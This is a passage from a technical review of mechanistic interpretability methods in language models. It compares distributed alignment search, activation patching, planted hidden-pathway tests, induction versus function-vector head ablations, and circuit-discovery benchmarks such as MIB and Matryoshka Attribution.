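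Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. They used DAS to look for the order of the two names in two places: the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP block and the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP block contributes little to the known circuit, and its output matrix maps 3,072 numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation cannot affect anything later. For the residual stream, they counted a direction as connected if the name movers' queries could read it. The table shows the average share of the logit difference that each swap removed. A value above 100% means the model favoured the other name on average after the swap.

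| What they swapped | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only its connected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP block, removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole activation did not reproduce it. The block could instead contain two real signals that normally cancel, with the swap changing only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because DAS also found a working direction after they replaced the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any MLP block between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

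Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, agree that the effect will be common. They reject the word "illusion" because they regard the effect as an ordinary consequence of how models distribute information over many units. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak because the MLP direction changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, whereas they report about 85% for DAS in their own work on another model. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a shift of nearly half the logit difference is large for one component, even if it rarely changes the answer. In their factual-recall experiments, the learned directions often changed the answer.

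Wu and colleagues also object that the test can reject a sound direction. In the three-unit network, the third unit's direction (0, 0, 1) splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Swapping along the second part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, but only because that part is shorter than length 1. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do in their test, gives 5 again. The misleading direction passes too, because only one direction can affect a single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works in a real MLP block.

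### Edits that leave the natural range

The misleading swap produced a combination of values, (3, 2, 1), that no input to the network can produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that this is common. For example, if natural activations fill a disc of radius 1, then $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ both lie on its edge, but copying the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the disc. They also measured departures from the natural distribution after adding a difference of means, DAS swaps and reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder.

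Moving activations outside their natural range is harmless for many claims if the change doesn't affect the rest of the model. Formally, a change $\delta$ is harmless to a later computation $\psi$ if $\psi(x + \delta) = \psi(x)$ for every relevant activation $x$. Leaving the natural range can be misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or circuit that stays inactive on natural inputs.

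Even adding a simple difference of means can change a network's answer through a unit that is inactive on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a network with a unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$, where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. The unit is zero on all four. Adding the difference of means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first class B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network switches its answer to A, as intended, but only because of this unit. Adding the same vector to the second class B activation also switches the answer to A, but through a unit that does contribute to that answer on natural inputs.

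An edit can also look harmless in the tested contexts but change the answer in others. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a term to the DAS objective that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy, but a hidden pathway could still be active.

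### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which edits succeed for the wrong reason, so Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were to choose "he" or "she" after prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", and "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet".

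A planted unit computes $\text{ReLU}(u \cdot x - b)$, where $x$ is the input to a later MLP block. They set $b$ slightly above the largest value of $u \cdot x$ on any benchmark prompt. If that value is 4 and $b$ is 4.5, the unit stays silent on every prompt and fires only when an edit pushes the projection above 4.5. Each test used 24 such units, in one of four designs:

- Silent units are new and write directly towards an answer.
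- Hijacked units drive one existing neuron.
- Distributed units spread the same drive over 64 existing neurons.
- In-range units spread it over 128 neurons and keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The first three designs are "unit-visible" because at least one neuron does something it never does naturally. Switching off the planted units shows whether an edit depended on them. For DAS trained with unit-visible pathways present, the next table gives the share of successful swaps in which those pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead.

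| Model | "He" or "she" | "Is" or "are" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

On the gender task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes relied mainly on pathways that the models never used on the benchmark prompts. The planted units had a strong effect, since exceeding the threshold by one natural standard deviation moved the logit difference by about 3. In-range pathways accounted for far fewer of DAS's successes on this task, between 6% and 25%. These figures describe what DAS does when a strong shortcut exists, not how often models contain one.

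Liu and Chen next looked for a way to recognise these cases without knowing where the pathways were. An obvious candidate is the distance from the edited activation to its nearest natural neighbour. Their own test instead looks at what happens later in the model. It reruns the edit while holding each later MLP neuron within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If $LD$ is the logit difference after the edit and $LD_{\text{clamped}}$ the value with this restriction, the score is

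$$\text{HPC} = \frac{\max\big(0,\; \text{sign}(LD)\,(LD - LD_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\text{median natural } |LD|}$$

HPC stands for hidden-pathway contribution. If an answer leads by 3 logits in the edited model and by 0.5 in the restricted run, and the typical natural lead is 2, the score is (3 − 0.5) / 2 = 1.25.

The next table shows how well each measure separated successes that depended on a planted pathway from other successes. The values are AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance level. The ranges cover both tasks and all four models.

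| Measure | Unit-visible pathways | In-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Keeping each later neuron in range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Also restoring natural combinations | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Distance was misleading on the gender task, where its score never exceeded 0.46. Successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did, possibly because a small push was enough to trigger the pathway. Kumaran and colleagues found that their edits shifted activations no more than natural trials differ from each other. Such a check makes general disruption less likely, but it cannot rule out a hidden pathway.

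Unit-visible pathways score high partly because the test is designed to detect exactly the kind of activity they produce. In-range pathways are the harder case. The third measure first moves each later layer's activation towards nearby natural activations. This step helped in most settings, but on the gender task in Qwen2.5-7B, no measure reliably beat chance.

Liu and Chen also tried to prevent the problem by penalising DAS for unnatural activity in later layers. On the gender task in GPT-2 small, the penalty cut the share of successes through unit-visible pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. It helped less when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. The success rate then fell from 66% to 17% with hijacked units, but only from 52.5% to 41% with silent units and from 34.5% to 30% with distributed ones.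 At least 92% of the remaining successes used a planted pathway.

Finally, they applied the test to unmodified models, adding the indirect-object task for all except Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary patching, differences of means and unrestricted DAS almost never relied on neurons outside their natural range, with at most 0.8% of successes scoring above 1 in any model or task. In Pythia-6.9B, they also prevented DAS from using its usual direction or the main direction of variation. It still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, but none of the 2,232 successes scored above 1. Success with the usual direction excluded therefore doesn't prove that there is a hidden pathway, because the genuine signal can extend over several directions.

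Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same restriction, 49 of its 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of its 71 on the gender task scored above 1, all from edits at the final token. These cases involved normally active neurons pushed outside their range, not silent neurons. Liu and Chen call them candidates because later layers may respond to the restriction itself and inflate the score.

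The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about unit-visible pathways. When pathways of known type were planted, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the successes that depended on unit-visible pathways but at most 2.6% of those that depended on in-range pathways. The test also does not cover attention heads or any position except the last.

### Steering a behaviour and explaining it

Someone who only wants to change a model's behaviour may not mind if an edit uses a hidden pathway, as long as it works on the intended inputs without side effects. One example is fact editing with ROME, which changes a stored fact, such as the city a landmark is in, by altering the output weights of one MLP block. Makelov and colleagues showed that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, ROME's edits closely resemble an edit along one direction of the block's activation. When they removed the part of that direction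 that cannot affect the output, the edit failed almost completely. ROME can therefore change a fact by editing a block that never stored it, so a successful edit does not show where the model stores the fact.

A claim about what a component does in ordinary runs needs evidence from those runs as well. The name-order direction in the residual stream has this support. Unedited prompts with different name orders have clearly different projections onto it, the S-inhibition heads write to it, and it has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream because everything written at a position passes through it, so an earlier component cannot send the same signal around the edit.

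A direction is less likely to work through a silent pathway if the method that found it did not optimise for changing the output. The sentiment directions from differences of means and probes were found this way, and they still reversed more than 80% of verdicts on template sentences. However, Grant and colleagues' example shows that a difference of means can activate a silent pathway by accident.

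## Where several methods were run on the same components

A head can have a striking attention pattern but hardly affect the answer, and an edit can change the answer through a pathway that the model never uses without the edit. These mismatches are hard to interpret when each method is run on a different model, task and set of heads, so some researchers have applied several methods to the same components. This makes it easier to tell whether a disagreement comes from a mistake or from the methods measuring different things.

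### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Researchers have used both induction heads and function-vector heads to explain how a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt compared the two in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave every head an induction score, based on its attention to repeated random tokens, and a function-vector score, based on how much its average output restores the right answer after the examples' labels are shuffled.

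The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. Seven models had no head in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high for function-vector score.

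This correlation distorts experiments that remove many heads. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% by induction score is about 20 heads, and the top 10% is 102. A function-vector head at the 92nd percentile for induction score falls in the top 10% but not the top 2%. Ablating the top 10% therefore also removes many strong function-vector heads.

Yin and Steinhardt mean-ablated between 1% and 20% of heads and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten solved examples in each prompt. Ablating the top induction heads lowered accuracy more than ablating random heads, as earlier papers had found. They then repeated the ablation but spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably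 when they spared the top induction heads.

A high induction score alone therefore does not make a head important for these tasks. The experiment cannot show which property matters in heads that rank high on both scores, because both tests leave those heads intact. The comparison also favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures their effect on the right answer, while the induction score only measures attention. Yin and Steinhardt computed the function-vector scores on tasks other than the 19 they tested, which prevents overfitting but does not remove this advantage.

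### How the metric changes the answer

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* had concluded that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt attribute the conflict mainly to the choice of metric. The earlier paper used the token-loss difference, or how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this metric, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

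The token-loss difference doesn't reflect damage that is the same at both positions. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 on the 50th token and 2.6 on the 500th, a difference of 0.4. Removing some heads might add 0.2 to both losses, which leaves the difference at 0.4. Removing others might add 0.05 to the first loss and 0.2 to the second, which lowers the difference to 0.25 even though it does less damage overall.

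*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) repeats Yin and Steinhardt's ablations on an ordinary model, a model that gained layers during training and a model that reuses some of its layers. Removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the effect then largely levelled off, while the effect of removing induction heads kept growing with position. In all three models, few-shot accuracy depended more on function-vector heads than on induction heads, and the reverse was true of the token-loss difference.

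The two metrics also measure different abilities. Long texts repeat names and phrases, which an induction head can copy. In the earlier example about opposites, an induction head can't copy the answer "slow" because it appears nowhere in the prompt. When a task depends on repeated sequences, induction heads can be essential. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models had to predict sequences of synthetic tokens. Zeroing all induction heads reduced performance to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and severely impaired one with 3 billion, while zeroing the same number of other heads had little effect.

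Model size also explains part of the conflict. In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest model, the two kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy, and the difference was greater in larger models. Much of the detailed work on induction heads used small models. Both the earlier and newer conclusions can therefore be correct for what was measured, but it would be a mistake to treat either as a claim about in-context learning in general.

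A head's scores can also change during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early on that later declined. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the opposite direction. They suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they did not test what happens if a model cannot form induction heads.

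*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads in three Pythia models into "writers" and "cancellers", so labeling heads by a single score may group together those with opposite roles.

When two scores are correlated, a combined intervention can test how the heads are related. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) follows up on a report that function-vector heads largely overlap with symbolic induction heads, which predict the next step of an abstract pattern such as ABA or ABB. The paper adds a function vector to Gemma 2 2B on prompts without examples, then ablates other heads.

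| Intervention | Accuracy on ABA | Accuracy on ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Function vector added | 86% | 89% |
| Vector added, 7 symbolic induction heads ablated | 65% | 89% |
| Vector added, 9 retrieval heads ablated | 13% | 29% |

The vector fully makes up for the missing symbolic induction heads on ABB and partly makes up for them on ABA. It cannot make up for missing retrieval heads, which turn the abstract pattern into a particular token. A correlation between scores could not have shown this difference.

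### Raising the induction score by training

If a high induction score caused better few-shot learning, training a model to have stronger induction heads should help it learn from examples. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz tested this by training models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some models only on natural text. For others, they added short snippets in which 20 random tokens appeared twice, with the second copy in either the same or reverse order. The snippets were frequent at first and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

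The snippets made induction heads appear about three layers earlier in the smallest model and two in the middle one, but few-shot results did not improve consistently. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on 19 tasks from the function-vector literature. Sabry and Belz describe the snippets as reliably increasing induction activity, but at this size the natural-text model had the earlier and higher peaks in induction score. The comparison at 1 billion parameters therefore cannot show that stronger induction heads fail to help.

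They then zeroed the head with the highest induction score in each layer and, for comparison, zeroed the same number of random heads. The table shows the relative change in the average score on the 19 tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With forward copying: induction heads removed | With forward copying: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
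| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

Removing the selected heads hurt the natural-text models most. Sabry and Belz conclude that these models depend on a few induction heads, while training with copying snippets produces redundant ones. A simpler possible explanation for the largest models is that the ablation removed twice as many induction heads from the natural-text model as from the model trained with forward copying. Sabry and Belz selected 30 heads in each of these 30-layer models, but only 12 had a positive induction score in the natural-text model and only 6 in the forward-copying model.

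Two differences between the studies could explain why the drop of 19.5% also seems to conflict with Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads hardly matter in large models. Sabry and Belz did not exclude function-vector heads from removal, and their largest model is only at the size above which Yin and Steinhardt saw the effect disappear. The increase of 17% after removing random heads from the smallest model shows that these percentages are noisy.

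### Heads that resemble human brain activity

*Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?* (Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues, 2026) reports three very different scores side by side. The study tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on completing abstract patterns. For example, given "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat", the next word is "risk". There were eight patterns, and every prompt began with three solved examples of the same pattern.

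- The brain score compares a head with EEG recordings of people doing a version of the task with icons. It measures whether the patterns that produce similar outputs in the head also produce similar signals over the front of the brain.
- The concept score measures whether a head's outputs are similar for the same pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across two answer formats.
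- The patching score measures how much a head's average output raises the probability of the right answer on a prompt with a scrambled pattern, much like the function-vector score.

Pinier and colleagues zeroed heads in the order of each ranking and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss for five random orders. The table shows the largest gap, averaged across models.

| Ranking | Largest loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
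|---|---|---|
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |

The correlation between brain and patching scores averaged only 0.017 across heads. The scores could both be right, because a head can distinguish the patterns in much the same way as the human brain does without contributing to the answer. It would be an error to infer one from the other, as researchers do when they take resemblance to brain activity as evidence of a shared computation.

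The brain score is also noisy. Eight patterns form only 28 pairs, so each head's score is a correlation over 28 values that are not independent. In a model with 5,120 heads, some will score high by chance, which makes the brain ranking more like a random one. A less noisy measure of the same resemblance could therefore show a larger effect on accuracy.

### Attention to the answer without an effect

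Pinier and colleagues found two recurring types among the heads with the highest brain scores. Repetition heads attend to symbols that repeat, and novelty heads attend to the symbol that appears only once, which people also tended to look at. This symbol is the right answer in five of the eight patterns, so an attention score for retrieval would make novelty heads look important.

In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 800 heads most similar to the novelty pattern lowered accuracy only from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads lowered median accuracy to below 50%. The heads with the highest patching scores attended to the same symbol, so attention patterns did not show which heads the answer depended on.

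However, the random heads were not matched by layer, and one of the paper's controls suggests that layer matters. When Pinier and colleagues removed 130 novelty heads chosen from roughly the same layers as the repetition heads, accuracy fell by 15 points, nearly twice the drop from removing the 800 top-ranked novelty heads. Removing the top-ranked heads may therefore have had a small effect partly because of the layers they lie in.

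Repetition heads seemed likely to supply the model's representation of the pattern, since they tended to have high concept scores and often lay in slightly earlier layers than the heads with the highest scores. To test this, Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 strongest repetition heads from Llama 3.1 70B, and accuracy fell from 70.5% to 65.0%. A probe trained on the outputs of later concept heads in the intact model still identified the pattern in 100% of cases after the removal. The similarity of the later heads' outputs across answer formats rose slightly, from 0.401 to 0.427.

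The repetition heads therefore contribute to the answer but aren't necessary for this representation. The probe's perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because it stayed at 100% in every condition, including the one that caused a 15-point drop. With only eight patterns to tell apart, a probe can remain perfect while the representation gets worse. The similarity measure was more sensitive and fell by 0.060 when the layer-matched novelty heads were removed.

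### Estimated and full patching

Some disagreements between methods are errors. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of full patching, so any difference between the two is an error in the estimate. Pinier and colleagues ran both methods on the same heads and prompts in Llama 3.1 70B before using attribution patching on the other models.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Size of the effects (Pearson correlation) | 0.983 |
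| Order of all heads (Spearman correlation) | 0.60 |
| Shared heads in the top 20 | 95% |
| Shared heads in the top 50 | 90% |
| Shared heads in the top 150 | 91% |

The first two figures are compatible because a few large effects dominate the Pearson correlation, while the rank correlation gives every head's rank the same weight. Suppose the true effects of five heads are 0.200, 0.100, 0.003, 0.002 and 0.001, and the estimates are 0.190, 0.110, 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003. The Pearson correlation is 0.997, but the rank correlation is only 0.60 because the estimates reverse the order of the three heads with the smallest effects.

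Attribution patching is therefore a good way to select the most important heads in this model, but it is of little use for telling whether the head ranked 2,000th matters more than the one ranked 3,000th. This check covers one model and one task, and gradient estimates can fail elsewhere for the reasons described earlier.

The mismatch between LOCOS and patching described earlier was of a different kind, because LOCOS leaves out the effects a component has through later components. The two rankings would therefore differ somewhat even if both measurements were exact.

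### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Researchers usually test a new method on their own choice of tasks, prompts and metrics. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), fixes these choices so that methods can be compared. It covers the indirect-object task, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks it performs well enough on.

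Every prompt comes with contrasting prompts that change one or more features. To test a circuit, the benchmark gives everything outside it the activations from a contrasting prompt. If $m$ is the logit of the original prompt's answer minus that of the contrasting prompt's answer, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit, with all components corrupted. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, −4 for the empty circuit and 2 for the circuit under test, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

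This value depends on the size of the circuit, so the benchmark asks for a series of circuits containing from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. Plotting faithfulness against the share of connections $k$ gives a curve, which Mueller and colleagues summarise in two ways:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \left|1 - f(C_k)\right|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when circuits favour the right answer more strongly. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuits' behaviour is from the full model's, so its best value is 0. If faithfulness is 0.5 over half of the range and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, as for a perfect copy of the model, but CMD is 0.5 because faithfulness is always 0.5 away from the full model's value of 1.

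The benchmark also includes a small transformer that the researchers trained to implement a chosen circuit for the indirect-object task. In this model, they can check directly whether a method ranks the real connections above the others, and they score the ranking with AUROC. The next table gives these scores and the results for the indirect-object task in two ordinary models.

| Method | AUROC on the built-in circuit | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen2.5 | CPR, GPT-2 small | CPR, Qwen2.5 |
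|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 2.30 | 1.21 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 1.20 | 0.26 |
| EAP-IG | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 1.85 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Information Flow Routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.31 |

EAP-IG did best overall. It beat full patching on Qwen2.5, although it only approximates the effects that full patching measures. One reason may be that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for full patching because it was so slow. A more fundamental reason is that full patching tests each connection while everything else is intact, so it misses interactions between the many connections that the benchmark corrupts at once.

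Information Flow Routes recovered the built-in circuit about as well as EAP-IG but did much worse in ordinary models. On the indirect-object task in Gemma and Llama, its CMD was worse than a random order's. The benchmark gives better scores to circuits that carry the difference between two prompts, and a graph from a single run cannot identify those circuits. The poor results are good evidence against using such a graph to find a minimal circuit for that difference, but they do not show that the graph is wrong about which components are active.

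The choice of ablation also affects the scores. On GPT-2 small, EAP's CMD was 0.03 with contrasting prompts and 0.29 with mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues expected this because the benchmark uses contrasting prompts. The benchmark's results therefore rank methods for one question and are less informative about others, such as which components let the model recognise that the next word should be a name.

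Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight methods from three teams. One team averaged three gradient estimates with a learned mask and raised CPR on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small to 2.43. Another discarded connections whose estimated effect was positive on some samples of prompts and negative on others. Its method gave low CMD on most tasks, but 0.45 for Llama on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG. The multiple-choice dataset has only 110 training examples, which may be too few to tell which signs are stable.

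### Several ways to divide the same heads

A second part of the benchmark tests how well methods find a variable inside an activation. For the indirect-object task, it uses the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues fitted the logit difference as a linear function of the two signals these heads carry, the position and the identity of the repeated name. They then swapped each signal between prompts and measured how far the model's logit difference was from the predicted one.

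| What they swapped | Error for position | Error for identity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
| Selected dimensions of the heads' outputs | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| Learned directions (DAS) | 2.20 | 2.08 |

The best split by whole heads assigned position to heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 and identity to head 8.10. Swapping dimensions or directions within the heads gave smaller errors than swapping whole heads, which suggests that position and identity are not fully separated by head. A researcher who could only patch whole heads might assign each head a single role and miss part of what it carries.

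DAS also did best on most other tasks, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the original dimensions. DAS has an advantage because it is trained directly on the effect that the benchmark measures. These results do not rule out the silent pathways described earlier.

Mueller and colleagues looked for a variable that records whether to carry the one in two-digit addition. In Gemma, no method did better than chance, and in Llama the evidence was weak. Agreement between the methods does not settle whether the variable exists, because they all assume that it lies along particular dimensions or directions.

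### Learned masks

A learned mask avoids testing connections one at a time. If $\alpha_H$ is the mask's weight for component $H$, between 0 and 1, and $h'$ is the component's output on the contrasting prompt, the blended output is

$$\alpha_H\, F_H(\text{inputs}) + (1 - \alpha_H)\, h'$$

Training a mask adjusts all its weights together, so it can account for components that matter only in combination. Most versions add a penalty that pushes the weights towards zero. The penalty's strength determines the circuit's size, so a researcher who wants circuits of several sizes has to train several masks.

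Matryoshka Attribution, by Arora and colleagues, trains a single ranking for all sizes. Each component has a score $s_H$, which starts at zero. Every training step has four parts:

1. Draw a random budget $k$, the total amount of weight to distribute.
2. Set $\alpha_H = \sigma(s_H + c_k)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function from the section on probes and $c_k$ is the number that makes the weights add up to $k$.
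3. Run the model with these weights and measure how strongly it favours the original answer.
4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent to make it favour that answer more.

If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1.5 gives them weights of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12, and a budget of 1 gives them 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04. The components keep the same order, and a larger budget never lowers any weight, so circuits from smaller budgets nest inside those from larger ones, like the dolls the method is named after.

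The method is closely related to gradient attribution. Arora and colleagues prove that with ordinary gradient descent, the expected scores after the first step are approximately a weighted form of integrated gradients, the technique behind EAP-IG. Later steps use gradients from a model already partly masked according to the current scores, so the ranking can reflect how components interact.

### What a score of 5.6 means

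Matryoshka Attribution's leaderboard score of 5.6 is an average CPR, and the next entry scored 1.95. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 favours the right answer exactly as strongly as the full model does. An average of 5.6 means that the circuits favour it far more strongly, presumably because they leave out components that push against the right answer, as the six-part pronoun circuit described earlier does.

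The two definitions also set a limit on how well these circuits can match the model:

$$\text{CMD} \ge \left|\int_0^1 \left(1 - f(C_k)\right)dk\right| = \left|1 - \text{CPR}\right|$$

Circuits with an average CPR of 5.6 must have an average CMD of at least 4.6, whereas a random order typically gets a CMD of about 0.75. The method trained the scores to favour the right answer, so its high CMD is not a failure. The benchmark allows separate circuits for the two measures, and a mask trained to reproduce the model's output could do much better on CMD. But the leading CPR score does not measure how completely the method explains the model.

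Arora and colleagues themselves identify two flaws in CPR. First, the logit difference has no upper limit, so very high faithfulness at some sizes can hide poor faithfulness at others. Second, CPR measures area on a linear scale, although the tested sizes are spaced roughly logarithmically. Circuits with more than half of the connections account for half of the area, while those with less than 1% account for only about a hundredth of it. A random order scores about 0.25 because its faithfulness rises from about 0 with half of the connections to 1 with all of them, and the area under that line is ½ × 0.5.

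They therefore propose another measure, compactness, which counts how often the original answer has a higher logit than the contrasting one, so a circuit cannot score above 100%. It measures the area with circuit size on a logarithmic scale, so that small circuits count for more. On compactness, Matryoshka Attribution is ahead of integrated gradients or slightly behind, depending on whether the components are blocks, neurons or other units. Its large lead thus depends on a metric that gives circuits higher scores for exceeding the model.

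### When two rankings disagree

Arora and colleagues also compared rankings of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, using the same prompts for each. The average CPR values below cover all 12 combinations of model and task.

| How they ranked the components | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.27 |
| Restoring one component in the corrupted run | 0.28 |
| Gradient at the clean prompt | 0.46 |
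| Corrupting one component in the clean run | 1.14 |
| Gradients averaged between the prompts | 1.28 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 2.06 |

Restoring components one at a time ranked them barely better than random, while corrupting them one at a time ranked them much better. Both measurements are exact, so measurement error doesn't explain the difference. The poor ranking from restoring suggests that these tasks often need several components together, in which case restoring just one has no effect.

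The gradient at the clean prompt estimates the effect of corrupting a component, so its ranking should match the one from real corruption. Where it does not, the estimate is wrong. Arora and colleagues found that the weaker gradient methods disagreed with Matryoshka Attribution much more about MLP blocks than about attention heads, while the ranking from real patches was close to Matryoshka Attribution's for both. A researcher who relies on a simple gradient should therefore first check its results for MLP blocks with real patches.

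Averaging gradients between the prompts scored slightly higher than real corruption, which it is meant to approximate. The averaging also changes the other components, which may make it more useful for choosing a set of components that must work while the rest are corrupted.

Some disagreements between methods are due to chance. When Arora and colleagues trained the same mask with three random seeds on the harder science questions in Llama, the average CPR was 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.43. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was 0.009. A gap of 0.4 between two methods could easily be due to chance on the first task, but would be unlikely to be on the second.
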